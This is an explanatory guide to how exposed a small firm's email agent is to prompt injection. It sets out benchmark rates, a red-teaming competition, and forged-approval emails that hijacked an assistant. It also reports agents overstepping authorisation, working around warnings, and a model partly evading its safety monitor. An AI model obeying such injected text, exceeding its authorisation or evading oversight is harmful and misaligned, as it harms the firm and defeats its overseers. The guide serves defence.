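| Gray Swan benchmark, fixed attacks | A success within 15 attempts | Off | 4.8% | 1.0% |
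| Browser, fixed attacks | Successful attempts | Off | 2.09% | 2.64% |
| Browser, fixed attacks | Successful attempts | On | 0% | 0% |
| Graphical computer use, adaptive attacker | Successful attempts | Off | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Graphical computer use, adaptive attacker | Successful attempts | On | 0.18% | 0.07% |
| Coding, strongest adaptive attacker | Successful attempts | Off | 90.93% | 56.87% |
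| Coding, strongest adaptive attacker | Successful attempts | On | 18.21% | 12.80% |

The browser rows are the closest to the firm's agent, but their zeros don't rule out a successful attack. If each scenario had a 2.7% chance of a successful attack, a run of 110 with no successes would still happen about one time in 20. Anthropic also reused attacks that red teamers, people who attack a system to test it, had developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and replayed them unchanged on the newer ones. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker who works on the current product would succeed.

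On the Gray Swan benchmark, most of the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were in graphical computer use. The attack success rate within 15 attempts was 4.1% for graphical computer use, compared with 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for agents that use tools without a graphical interface. An agent that reads mail through a mail tool and then works in a browser by clicking could face the 0.0% rate while reading mail and the 4.1% rate while browsing.

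The thinking setting can also make a large difference. With the safeguards off, the adaptive attacker in graphical computer use succeeded in 0.18% of attempts on Opus 5 with thinking and 3.57% without it. Older system cards are unreliable on this point because some Claude 5 runs labelled "without thinking" had thinking on, as Gray Swan discovered.

Anthropic has since released newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), and its system card has a section on prompt injection (Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). For owners who choose Fable 5.2, that section is a better guide than the table above, because rates can change a lot between versions. On the same Gray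 Swan benchmark, for example, the rate of successful injection within 15 attempts was 6.5% for Fable 5 and 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

A firm with 150 messages a day may want a cheaper model. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5 costs 90% less than its predecessor for shorter requests. Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's bigger models in resisting adaptive attackers, but it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. Most of its remaining weakness was in graphical computer use, so the saving is easier to justify for an agent without a browser.

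### Comparing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra

When Anthropic released Opus 5, its figures looked better than they do in the September table. The Decoder reported that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on. With them off, the success rate was 3.7%. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate was 2.0% within 15 attempts. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reported a rate of 0.2% for a single attempt.

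By September, Opus 5's injection success rate within 15 attempts had risen from 2.0% to 4.8%, although the model had not changed. Gray Swan's benchmark had grown from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic had also started to include answers from the older models that take over when a filter is triggered. A new model's score is therefore comparable with an old score for its predecessor only if both come from the same edition of the test.

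OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks in the company's own test, so 0.21% succeeded. This figure can't be compared directly with Opus 5's original 0.2% for a single attempt, because the two tests used different attacks and different tasks.

Companies publish different kinds of results. VentureBeat compared the safety documents for several companies' models, including two from spring 2026. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 with known attacks on connectors, which link a model to outside services, and published a single score. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four settings and showed how the attack success rate rose with repeated attempts in three of them. Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x, and Meta used AgentDojo, a test with 97 tasks. If OpenAI kept its method for GPT-6 Astra, the 99.79% covers attacks OpenAI already knew about. It would then be a reasonable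 sign of how the agent handles familiar attack emails, but would poorly predict how it handles new attacks.

Gray Swan's benchmark gives a fairer comparison because it uses the same collection of attacks on models from different companies. In the September results, the best model from outside Anthropic was Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is still somewhat uneven, because Gray Swan ran the newest Claude models with Anthropic's general filters on and tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also chose which results to publish. These differences probably don't explain a gap as large as the one between 1.0% and 24%, but they could easily explain a gap of a few points.

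### What a public competition found

The attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark come from competitions that anyone can enter. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 participants competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks. They attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 18 involved tools, 15 coding and 8 graphical computer use.

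Each scenario began with an ordinary request from a user. The participant could write one piece of outside text, such as the body of an email, and had to use it to make the agent take a specific harmful action. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent mail, and the participant had to make the assistant mark an email about an important contract deadline as read and omit that email from its summary. An attack generally counted only if the agent also gave the user a final answer with no sign that anything had gone wrong. Software usually checked the action, and a language model graded the answer.

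Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant, if at all. Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants could watch how the agent reacted before deciding whether to enter an attempt for judging. They entered only 67,634, of which 12.8% succeeded.

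Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several companies' models. An attacker who finds one of these doesn't need to study the firm first.

Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound for a single exchange, not an estimate of how often real attacks work. Participants could read the conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action to cause, whereas someone who emails the firm has neither advantage. But participants couldn't send a second message that built on the agent's response. The rates are also lower than they would be for this firm because the competition counted an attack as successful only if the agent concealed it. If the agent sent out a client's contract at 1 a.m. and reported it at 8, the competition would have recorded a failed attack even though the contract had been leaked.

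The models in this competition are now at least a generation old, and most ran without extended thinking. The owner can therefore learn more from how much the success rates varied between models, and how easily attacks transferred from one model to another, than from the exact percentages.

### Emails that claim the user has already agreed

In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) used emails that looked like routine business and falsely claimed that the user had already approved the request. These emails are closer to ordinary fraud than the text in many injection tests, which is meant to override the agent's instructions.

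The target was an email assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The user gave it a task, such as summarising the inbox, that didn't authorise it to send anything, but its standing instructions allowed it to send mail without asking when appropriate. With a first, unrefined set of emails, the assistant sent a message in one in 150 scenarios (0.67%).

The researchers then had a second copy of the model write the attack emails, while a judge model examined each response and suggested improvements. The attacker had three series of up to 15 emails for each scenario and succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios.

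Its most common method was to forge a quotation of an earlier message from the user. The assistant had recognised the unrefined email as an injection, but when the claim that the user had approved appeared inside a forged quotation, it treated the approval as fact. Its reasoning no longer distinguished what the user had said from what the sender attributed to the user.

The attacker's first email already worked in 61.4% of cases. Much of the rise therefore came from a better kind of email rather than from repeated correction. The best emails also worked on models they had not been written for, succeeding 92.6% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro, 89.3% against GPT-5.2 and 63.3% against GPT-5.4.

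Injection detectors may not help here. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's detector, on thousands of pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in one clause, and only one of them claimed a false authorisation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59. The false claims contained none of the usual wording of an injection, and nothing in the email could show whether the user had agreed.

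For the 96.7% figure, an attack counted as a success if the assistant sent any email that the user hadn't authorised, often a routine confirmation, so the figure doesn't show that the assistant would have forwarded a password-reset code as readily. The attacker could also read the assistant's standing instructions and got detailed feedback after every attempt. A real sender has less information, although a reply from the agent would show that an email had worked.

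Agents also overstepped in these tests when there was no attacker. In each of 100 scenarios, a colleague's email asked for something the user had authorised and also asked the agent to write to someone outside the organisation, which the user had not authorised. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to the outsider in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2. When the user had stated that outside messages needed approval, the rate fell to zero for Sonnet and GPT-5.4 and to 12% for GPT-5.2. The firm can add this rule to its agent's instructions in a minute, though the test doesn't show that it would stop a determined attacker.

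### Does the impossibility argument survive an outside check?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests. Suppose a supplier's email says that the firm's owner agreed by phone to new bank details. The agent receives the same text whether the owner did agree or an attacker invented the call.

Let p be the probability that the agent changes the bank details after reading this email. If the claim is false, the agent makes a harmful change with probability p. If the claim is true, it wrongly refuses with probability 1 − p. The two error rates always add up to the same total:

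p + (1 − p) = 1

So at least one of them must be 50% or more. This is also true of a more intelligent model, because its input contains nothing that distinguishes the true claim from the false one.

The proof is valid, but it applies only when the two situations look identical to the agent. An outside check can distinguish them. If someone at the firm calls the supplier on a number from the firm's own records, the supplier will confirm a true claim and deny a false one, so the agent can accept the first and refuse the second. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge in their appendix that a trusted verifier can remove the ambiguity, and that the theorem doesn't prove that such identical-looking pairs exist in every deployment.

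Their title therefore depends on a further claim, that some dangerous action will always remain which the available checks don't cover. They reason that attackers can invent endless circumstances, while each check deals with only some of them. This argument is persuasive for an agent that may do anything requested in its mail, but much weaker for one with a short list of risky actions, because the firm can require a check before each of those actions and leave the other claims unverified.

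The check has to use something the attacker can't write to. That rules out a phone number in the email's signature, a quoted thread and the agent's own notes. It also rules out a reply from the usual address if someone has taken over the supplier's mailbox.

If no check is available, the firm still doesn't have to treat the two errors as equally bad. Say that holding up a genuine change of bank details costs $50 in staff time and delay, while accepting a false one costs $20,000. Let q be the share of such emails that are false. Refusing is cheaper when

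20,000q > 50(1 − q)

which is true once more than about one such email in 400 is false. At these prices, the agent should leave the change to a person. The firm loses some of the convenience it wanted from the agent, and this is the trade-off that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe.

### What happens when an attacker tries again

An attacker who fails can send another email. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, and the result of one doesn't affect the next, the chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance P of at least one success is therefore

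P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Opus 5's original result of 2.0% within 15 attempts corresponds to a per-attempt success probability, p, of about 0.135%. For the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts, the formula gives 1 − 0.98^(200/15), or about 24%. An attacker who sent one email a day would reach 200 attempts in less than seven months. With the later figure of 4.8% within 15 attempts, the chance over 200 is about 48%, and with Fable 5.1's 1.0% it is about 13%.

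Real attempts are not independent, and published results show how far off the formula is. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after one, 10 and 100 attempts with strong attacks. The table also uses the September results for Opus 5 and Fable 5 and the graphical test of Opus 4.6, without safeguards.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula's prediction | Reported result |
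|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula's estimate is too high every time, and for Opus 4.5 the error grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose half of all agents resist every attempt and the other half fail 10% of the time. The average rate is 5%, from which the formula predicts a 99% chance of success within 100 attempts. But an attacker would eventually beat only 50% of the agents, because the rest never fail. Whenever the success rate varies between agents, putting the average into the formula overstates the chance of success over repeated attempts. Resending a failed email also adds little to that chance, since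 a model that has ignored it once will often ignore it again.

This is limited comfort for the firm, which doesn't know whether its agent belongs to the resistant half.

The formula can also greatly underestimate the chance of success, because attackers learn. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's unrefined emails succeeded 0.67% of the time. At that rate, the formula gives a 26% chance of at least one success in 45 independent attempts, but the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of scenarios. It had switched to a different kind of email, so the original rate no longer applied.

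An attacker can also buy the agent that the firm uses, practise on it 200 times and send the firm only the email that worked, so the firm sees a single attempt. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes could, if the attack works, compromise every agent that summarises it. The firm may therefore face an attack that nobody developed specifically for it.

In the public competition, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. This doesn't establish that p is constant, because the count combines many participants, some of whom reused strategies that had already worked. The count also doesn't measure how long an attacker would need to first break into a particular agent.

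### A rough estimate for the firm

For the example firm, assume that 20 emails a year contain an injection aimed at its agent. This number is a guess, and nobody has published a reliable one for small firms. The chance of at least one success in a year then depends on which test the owner believes:

- At 0.07% per attempt, the single-attempt rate for Fable 5.1 on Gray Swan's benchmark, it is about 1.4%.
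- At 2.64%, the browser rate for Fable 5.1 without safeguards, it is about 41%.
- At 18.21%, the rate for Opus 5 with safeguards against the strongest attacker in coding, it is about 98%.

The 98% figure is probably far too high for ordinary attack mail, because the coding attacker is much better informed than a stranger with the firm's email address. The 1.4% figure is probably too low for someone who has practised on the same product. With a range this wide, the owner can't justify a plan that works only if the agent is never hijacked, and should give less weight to a vendor's improvement from, say, 2% to 1% than to removing one of the agent's more dangerous powers.

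The owner can test the firm's own set-up by giving a copy of the agent a test mailbox and sending it harmless injections, such as a request to add a particular word to the summary. Even a small test may expose an agent that often follows injections, but it can't show that an agent is safe. If 20 injections all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%, using the same one-in-20 standard as before. To bring that limit down to 1%, the owner would need 299 varied attempts with no successes, and would have to start again whenever the vendor changed the model.

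## Judging what changes when nobody is watching the agent

An email that hijacks an agent at noon would probably also hijack it at midnight, but at noon someone may stop the agent within minutes. If the hijacking happens on a Friday night, the agent could keep following the attacker's instructions until Monday morning.

Running an agent unattended can raise the risk in six ways, and the evidence for them is uneven. Some effects have been measured (someone counted how often they happen), some have been demonstrated (someone showed they can happen), and some are only argued from how the products work.

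### Products built to run unattended

People install OpenClaw on their own machine to run an agent they can reach through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. Its scheduler runs the agent for recurring jobs, such as checking an inbox every 30 minutes, which is an example from OpenClaw's *Automation*. Owners can also write standing orders, which give the agent "permanent operating authority" for a defined job. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, most chat channels answer an unknown sender with a pairing code and don't pass the message to the agent. But an agent assigned to check the inbox will still read strangers' emails unless the owner uses an optional plugin that filters by sender.

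OpenAI announced ChatGPT Work on 9 July 2026. Its cloud version adds features to ordinary ChatGPT including a browser, files that remain between sessions, scheduled prompts and sub-agents that handle parts of a task (Willison, 2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Work*). CFOtech US reports that users decide what it can access, when it checks in and when it needs approval.

On 29 September, OpenAI introduced "dots", agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. Keverenge writes in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (2026) that every dot gets a browser and a computer in the cloud, and that plugins can link it to over 4,000 apps. The user can set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

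According to an appendix to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a confirmation policy tells the dot when it must ask the user before acting. In auto-review, a second model judges certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. OpenAI also monitors dots for misbehaviour, and the most serious alerts page its security team. When OpenAI tested whether the model could evade this monitoring, the model had some success in keeping its behaviour below the level that pages the team.

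Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in March, called auto mode, in which software makes these decisions. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode. An October update extended the change to most Claude apps, so it now affects people who never write code. If the software blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person, so an unattended session presumably waits until someone returns.

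### Reading more strangers' text

The example firm receives 150 messages a day. If the owner asks for a summary of one thread, the agent reads that thread. An agent that checks the inbox every half hour reads every message, including junk that a person would have deleted, and may open the links. It very likely reads more hostile messages as a result, and OpenAI gives the same reason for testing dots separately, but nobody has published how large the increase is.

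OpenAI tested whether a large volume of attacks weakens an agent's resistance. In each of 100 simulations, a dot received 500 emails, 166 of them attacks written by an automated attacker that knew the confirmation policy, the task and the dot's tools. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. OpenAI then let the attacker refine one email at a time using the dot's responses, and none of the 2,638 attempts across 100 series succeeded either.

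These are the most relevant published results for a mailbox agent, and they are very good, but they don't rule out failure. By the one-in-20 standard, 100 series without a successful attack are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3% per series. A third of the mail in the bulk test was hostile, which may have made the model more cautious than it would be with one hostile email among thousands. Gray Swan tested the same underlying model, with safeguards on, in coding, tool use and graphical computer use, and estimated an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts.

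People also attacked dots, often by posing as colleagues or other services. Their attempts to send data from a company address to a Gmail address all failed, but early tests exposed weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures. OpenAI tightened the confirmation policy, which fixed the problem in the scenarios it retested, including some where the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

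Known vulnerabilities remain, though OpenAI says exploiting them typically takes a lot of preparation, along with either highly permissive prompts or advanced techniques across several services. Permissive prompts deserve the firm's attention because an owner who wants the mail finished by Monday has good reason to write one, such as "deal with everything and don't wait for me".

### Losing the person who might notice

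In Anthropic's study of coding agents, paid testers watching the agent caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands, and they caught fewer as sessions went on. Nobody has published a similar study for email. A bookkeeper might recognise a false supplier more easily than a programmer recognises a bad command, or might approve the supplier because forwarding invoices is routine.

People can also notice an attack without an approval prompt. A colleague may see a strange message in the sent folder, or a client may call to ask why the bank details have changed. On a weekday this can happen within an hour, but at the weekend both offices are closed. This part of the effect rests on argument, and it matters most for harm that builds up over time.

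### Doing more before anyone steps in

Researchers have shown that one hijacked session can do several kinds of damage. Zenity Labs used a single hostile email to get into three accounts. Nobody has measured how much more damage a hijacked agent does in a weekend than in an hour.

OpenAI measured how agents drift without an attacker. It gave dots chains of related tasks in one persistent environment, where the limits of what the user had authorised often changed without an explicit announcement. Dots overstepped those limits in 8.6% of samples with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% with ten. The violations were moderate, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one or editing a shared document, and OpenAI saw no severe breach.

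Some increase is inevitable, because more tasks give more chances to overstep. If the risk per task were constant, going from seven tasks in total to twelve would raise 8.6% to about 14.3%:

1 − (1 − 0.086)^(12/7) ≈ 0.143

The observed 19.7% is higher, so later tasks may be riskier than earlier ones. The difference could also be chance, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of samples for these rates.

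Time alone seems to matter less. OpenAI tested how often the model worked around a warning when its simulated time budget was four minutes, 30 minutes, four hours or a year. The rate stayed between 15.0% and 17.2%. For the firm, this suggests that a night spent on one long job is safer than one spent on forty small jobs for different clients, and handling a mailbox is a series of small jobs.

### Leaving permissions open between tasks

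Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes on software, quotes OpenAI's promise in its 25 August release notes that ChatGPT Work never sees the user's password on the signed-in websites it can use. But while a person usually logs out after finishing with the bank, the agent's session can stay open for later tasks. An injection in Tuesday's email could then make the agent use a login that the owner opened on Monday for something else. ChatGPT Work asks for confirmation before a payment or reservation, though Foma points out that the release notes include no promise that it will list the details it is about to submit.

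The convenience and the exposure are both real, but the added risk has been argued rather than measured directly. The closest measurement concerns permissions that change during a task. OpenAI tested dots in 49 such cases, and they passed 45, including all 17 in which the user explicitly changed a permission. This is reassuring for owners who remember to withdraw access, but an open session is more often one the owner has forgotten.

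OpenClaw gives every incoming Gmail message its own session, so text from one message doesn't remain in the prompt for the next. But OpenClaw warns that separate sessions don't remove the agent's permissions to use its tools or files. A single hostile email can therefore still cause the agent to misuse anything the agent can access.

### Storing instructions for later

Researchers have demonstrated attacks that poison an agent's memory, including one of the July attacks that Constantin discusses. Products that run on a schedule give such attacks more opportunities. OpenClaw keeps standing orders in ordinary files and adds them to every session. If the agent can edit those files, a stranger's instruction could be saved there and treated as the owner's in every later session. ChatGPT Work's scheduled prompts and lasting files raise the same concern, although no published test shows how often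 injected instructions end up in them.

OpenClaw removed one such route in its August release, when it stopped extracting follow-up tasks from conversations on its own. It now creates a reminder or scheduled job only when someone explicitly sets one up. OpenClaw gives no security reason for the change, but an owner comparing products should ask whether the agent can still create its own tasks. At the example firm, a job that an injection schedules on Saturday could run every night until someone checks the job list.

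### Passing messages to other agents

In 2023, Greshake and colleagues demonstrated that an injection could spread from one assistant to the next when their mock assistant forwarded a hostile message to its owner's contacts. OpenAI has since measured part of this problem by giving agents a browsing task and leaving a simulated message board where they would find it. The board contained planted instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never followed them, although it interacted with the board in 27% of runs, and dots never interacted with the board.

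OpenAI designed and repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% isn't a forecast. The zero is limited too, because the test doesn't cover messages between agents that work for the same user, which OpenAI had noticed in internal testing. That is the more likely case at a small firm, where an email agent might pass invoices to a bookkeeping agent that has no reason to distrust it.

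According to OpenClaw, its agents can message each other by default, and an empty list of permitted pairs allows every pair. An agent with the message tool can also send messages across conversations and chat services by default. The bookkeeping agent may therefore act on instructions from a stranger's email it never read, because another agent passed them on.

### A supervised day and an unattended weekend

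The firm's expected loss per month is

E = H × s × L

where H is the number of hostile emails per month, s is the chance that one succeeds and L is the loss when it does. For H, take the earlier guess of 20 a year, or about 1.67 a month. No published source gives L for a small firm, so the losses below are assumptions too. For s, take 2.64%, the browser rate for Claude Fable 5.1 without safeguards. Together they give 0.044 successes a month, or one about every 23 months.

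The loss depends on how long the agent runs after the hijacking. Suppose it costs $2,000 at once, for a leaked thread and the clean-up, and $500 for every further hour in which the agent leaks files or writes to clients:

L = 2,000 + 500t

On a supervised day, someone checks the agent's work every hour, so an attack that arrives at a random moment has an average of half an hour before the next check. The unattended weekend lasts 62 hours, from 6 p.m. on Friday to 8 a.m. on Monday, so the average is 31 hours. The table also includes a second kind of loss, in which the agent hands over a reset code for the payroll account and the attacker takes $10,000 within minutes. Each column's monthly figures are calculated as if every hostile email arrived under that column's conditions.

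| | Supervised day | Unattended weekend |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average time before someone stops the agent | 0.5 hours | 31 hours |
| Loss per success, if it grows by the hour | $2,250 | $17,500 |
| Expected loss per month | $99 | $770 |
| Loss per success, if it happens at once | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected loss per month | $440 | $440 |

A loss that grows by the hour is nearly eight times as expensive over the weekend. Hourly checks save nothing if the whole loss happens at once, because the person arrives after the money has gone. The number of emails and the success rate don't affect this comparison, as long as they are the same in both columns. Whether supervision is worth paying for depends on how the loss grows over time, which the owner can estimate from the list of actions and accounts.

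The cost depends most on the success rate. The weekend figure of $770 a month would fall to about $20 at a success rate of 0.07% and rise to about $5,300 at 18.21%. The number of hostile emails could be wrong by a similar factor.

The firm also doesn't lose the average of $770 every month. It loses nothing in most months and $17,500 about once every two years. An attacker who sends the email at 6 p.m. on Friday gets the full 62 hours, which would cost the firm $33,000. A firm that couldn't survive that loss shouldn't rely much on the average.

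Occasional checks greatly reduce the gradual kind of loss. If the owner checks the log at 6 p.m. on Saturday and Sunday, the average wait falls to about 11 hours and the expected loss to about $330 a month. This assumes that the owner recognises a hijacking in the log, which is optimistic if it appears there as just one more forwarded invoice.

### When an unattended agent may be safer

There are serious reasons to think supervision is overrated. Models have improved quickly. On Gray Swan's benchmark, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 27.0% of the time, more than three times the rate for GPT-6 Astra. People also get worse at reviewing actions as they see more of them, a problem software doesn't have. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers mostly let through.

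In the firm's calculation, if the person on the supervised day blocks 13.6% of harmful actions before they happen, the expected loss falls from $99 to about $86 a month. If an automatic check blocks 89% of them at the weekend, the expected loss falls from $770 to about $85. On these assumptions, the unattended weekend with the check is no more dangerous than the supervised day without it. For the loss that happens at once, the weekend is much safer, at about $48 compared with $380 for the supervised day.

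This result is fragile. Anthropic tested commands in a coding environment, and it sells the product that did well. Forwarding an invoice looks less alarming than deleting a database, so a check might miss more of the bad actions by the firm's agent. At a miss rate of 30%, the weekend would cost about $230 a month. OpenAI found that its own reviewer for dots was somewhat weaker when it was unclear whether the user had authorised an action, and forged approvals in emails are meant to create that doubt.

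A better model isn't enough on its own. OpenClaw tells its users that the choice of model is now a real protection, but also that attackers who adapt to published defences have beaten them more than 80% of the time. It recommends keeping fixed limits on tools to prevent any damage the owner couldn't accept. OpenAI confines the persistent agents it runs internally to a sandbox, gives them identities and logs their activity.

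An automatic check lowers the total risk when it replaces a person who was approving almost everything and the agent's access stays the same. Letting the same agent run all weekend with the same safeguards raises the risk. If the loss grows by the hour, the attack success rate would have to fall nearly eightfold to offset the longer run, but it fell a little over threefold from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

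Owners may also offset the improvement by giving the agent more to do. If the firm moves to a model that is three times as resistant and then connects an account where a successful attack would cost ten times as much, its expected loss more than triples.

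## Limiting the agent's access so that a successful injection does little

The owner can't rule out a hijacking, so limits on the agent have to assume that some injection will work. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make the same assumption in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, and argue that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current language models, and recommend building agents that can do less.

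The owner can withhold access or have ordinary software check how the agent uses it. Withholding is simpler and usually stronger, because an injection can't misuse a mailbox that the agent can't open. The options below run roughly from strongest to weakest, and the owner can combine them.

### Leaving the main mailbox unconnected

Without access to the firm's main mailbox, a hijacked agent can't search old correspondence, read reset codes or write to clients from the firm's real address. The agent can still work on what people give it, such as a pasted thread or an uploaded invoice. But the firm can't leave it to handle email overnight, because someone has to choose and hand over each item.

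An agent without a mail tool can still receive an injection in text that people paste. It can also read copies of email if it has access to customer-management software, which often logs every message, or to a document drive, which may hold exported threads. To check for such access, the owner can ask the agent to find a distinctive sentence from yesterday's email.

### Giving the agent its own address

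A new mailbox for the agent starts with no old mail and no accounts tied to it. Staff forward messages to it, or customers write to it directly about one kind of business, such as appointments. An attacker whose injection succeeds can then steal only what people have sent there. But the agent can't look up what a client agreed to last spring unless someone forwards that thread.

The separation between the agent's mailbox and the main one tends to weaken over time. If the agent's mailbox receives 40 messages a day, it holds 14,600 after a year, whereas deleting everything older than 30 days keeps it at about 1,200. A colleague may sign up for a service with the agent's address, which makes it a recovery address again. The worst mistake is a rule that forwards everything from the main mailbox to the agent's, because that includes the password-reset messages.

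### Keeping reset and sign-in mail out of reach

Firms whose work depends on connecting the agent to the main mailbox can still move account recovery elsewhere. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why this matters even for an agent with a narrow job. Alice's assistant sends her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting, so a stranger who gets the calendar through an injection learns nothing that an honest request wouldn't have revealed. But if the assistant can also see a reset code, an injection can make it add the code to the reply, which no honest request would do.

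To move account recovery out of the agent's mailbox, the owner opens a second mailbox that only people can read and registers it with each of the 40 services. At ten minutes per service and $30 an hour, this costs about $200 once. The earlier estimate put the loss from theft of a payroll reset code at $440 a month, assuming a success rate of 2.64%, so the change would pay for itself in about two weeks. At a success rate of 0.07%, it would take 17 months. The agent can still do most of its useful work, though it can no longer sign itself in with emailed codes. Some services may keep the old address as a second recovery option, so the owner should repeat the "forgot password" test afterwards.

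A mail filter is a weaker substitute. It diverts reset messages, codes and magic links to a different mailbox before the agent can read them. A separate folder doesn't help if the agent can read every folder. The filter also has to recognise each service's wording. Suppose it catches the reset mail from 33 of the 35 services whose accounts the mailbox can unlock. An attacker who requests a reset at all 35 still gets into two accounts, and the firm may not know which two. A filter strict enough to catch everything will also divert some ordinary mail, such as a courier's delivery code.

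Some jobs, such as signing up for a new service, require the agent to read an emailed code. *Who Grants the Agent Power?* (2025) tests a way to allow this without giving the agent access to all sign-in mail. The agent's task was to register for an app, and software gave it brief read-only access to mail from the app's domain. The verification email contained an injection telling the agent to forward the user's mail. The software blocked the forwarding, the agent completed the registration, and the access then expired. This was one demonstration on a simulated phone. While it has access, the agent can still read any code from that sender, so the method suits a new account better than one that already holds something valuable.

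### Letting the agent read and draft but not send

An agent without a sending tool can still sort mail and write drafts for a person to send. This stops it from emailing secrets to a stranger or fraudulent messages to clients. Nylas, which sells software for connecting programs to mailboxes, says 80% of useful email-agent work needs no sending, but cites no source. Replies are slower, because a customer who writes at 11 p.m. gets no answer until morning.

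It's better to remove a tool than to rely on the agent to refuse to use it. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) describes a connector between AI assistants and a mail service. One of the connector's settings lets the assistant file, label and draft mail, but leaves the five tools that send mail out of the assistant's tool list. Considus argues that a model can be persuaded to drop a refusal, but persuasion can't give it a tool that has been removed.

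A person may still send a bad draft. Layout commands can't hide text in the plain-text drafts that Fowler describes, but the drafts can still contain invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an injection could use these characters to smuggle private data into a reply that looks normal. Ordinary software can strip them from every draft. The browser is the bigger gap, because an agent that can't send email can still leak the contents of messages by opening a web address.

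### Restricting recipients and websites

If the agent must send mail, software can check each recipient against a list of approved addresses before sending a message. Nylas recommends checking the CC and BCC fields as well, and says most internal agents write to fewer than 20 addresses. The check blocks email to any address not on the list, even if the model follows an injected instruction to send it. But it also stops the agent from answering new customers, which is the main reason some firms have one.

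Considus' connector uses a looser rule than a fixed list of allowed addresses, which lets the agent do more of its email work. It records where each address first appeared and blocks mail to any address that appeared only in the text of a message or an attachment. This stops an injected instruction to forward invoices to a third address, but the agent can still reply to anyone who wrote to it, including an attacker, so a fixed list is safer for an agent that can search old mail.

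Neither rule checks the content of a message. As Nylas acknowledges, a recipient list won't block a hostile message to a legitimate client. A limit on the number of messages reduces the damage if the owner sets it low enough. Nylas gives the example of 50 an hour, which would allow 3,100 messages over the firm's 62-hour weekend. A limit of 20 per calendar day would allow 80.

A list of permitted websites stops the agent from opening an attacker's page or sending data to an attacker's server, but it also stops the agent from following most links in the mail. The list can fail if an approved site stores what visitors submit, as happened at Superhuman, or if an approved site's domain expires, as happened at Salesforce. The owner should therefore ask who could read what the agent types on each site.

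### Using a browser profile with no logged-in sessions

A browser profile is a separate set of logins, saved passwords and history. In an empty profile, a hijacked agent can't change a delivery address on a shopping site or share a folder from an online drive, because it would first have to sign in. For the same reason, the agent can't do legitimate tasks on those sites either.

Removing logged-in sessions and saved passwords from the agent's browser is the weakest of the six options if the agent still reads sign-in mail, because it can log in again with an emailed code or magic link. Syncing the browser profile with the owner's browser may also restore the saved passwords. It's safest to start each run with a new profile and delete it at the end.

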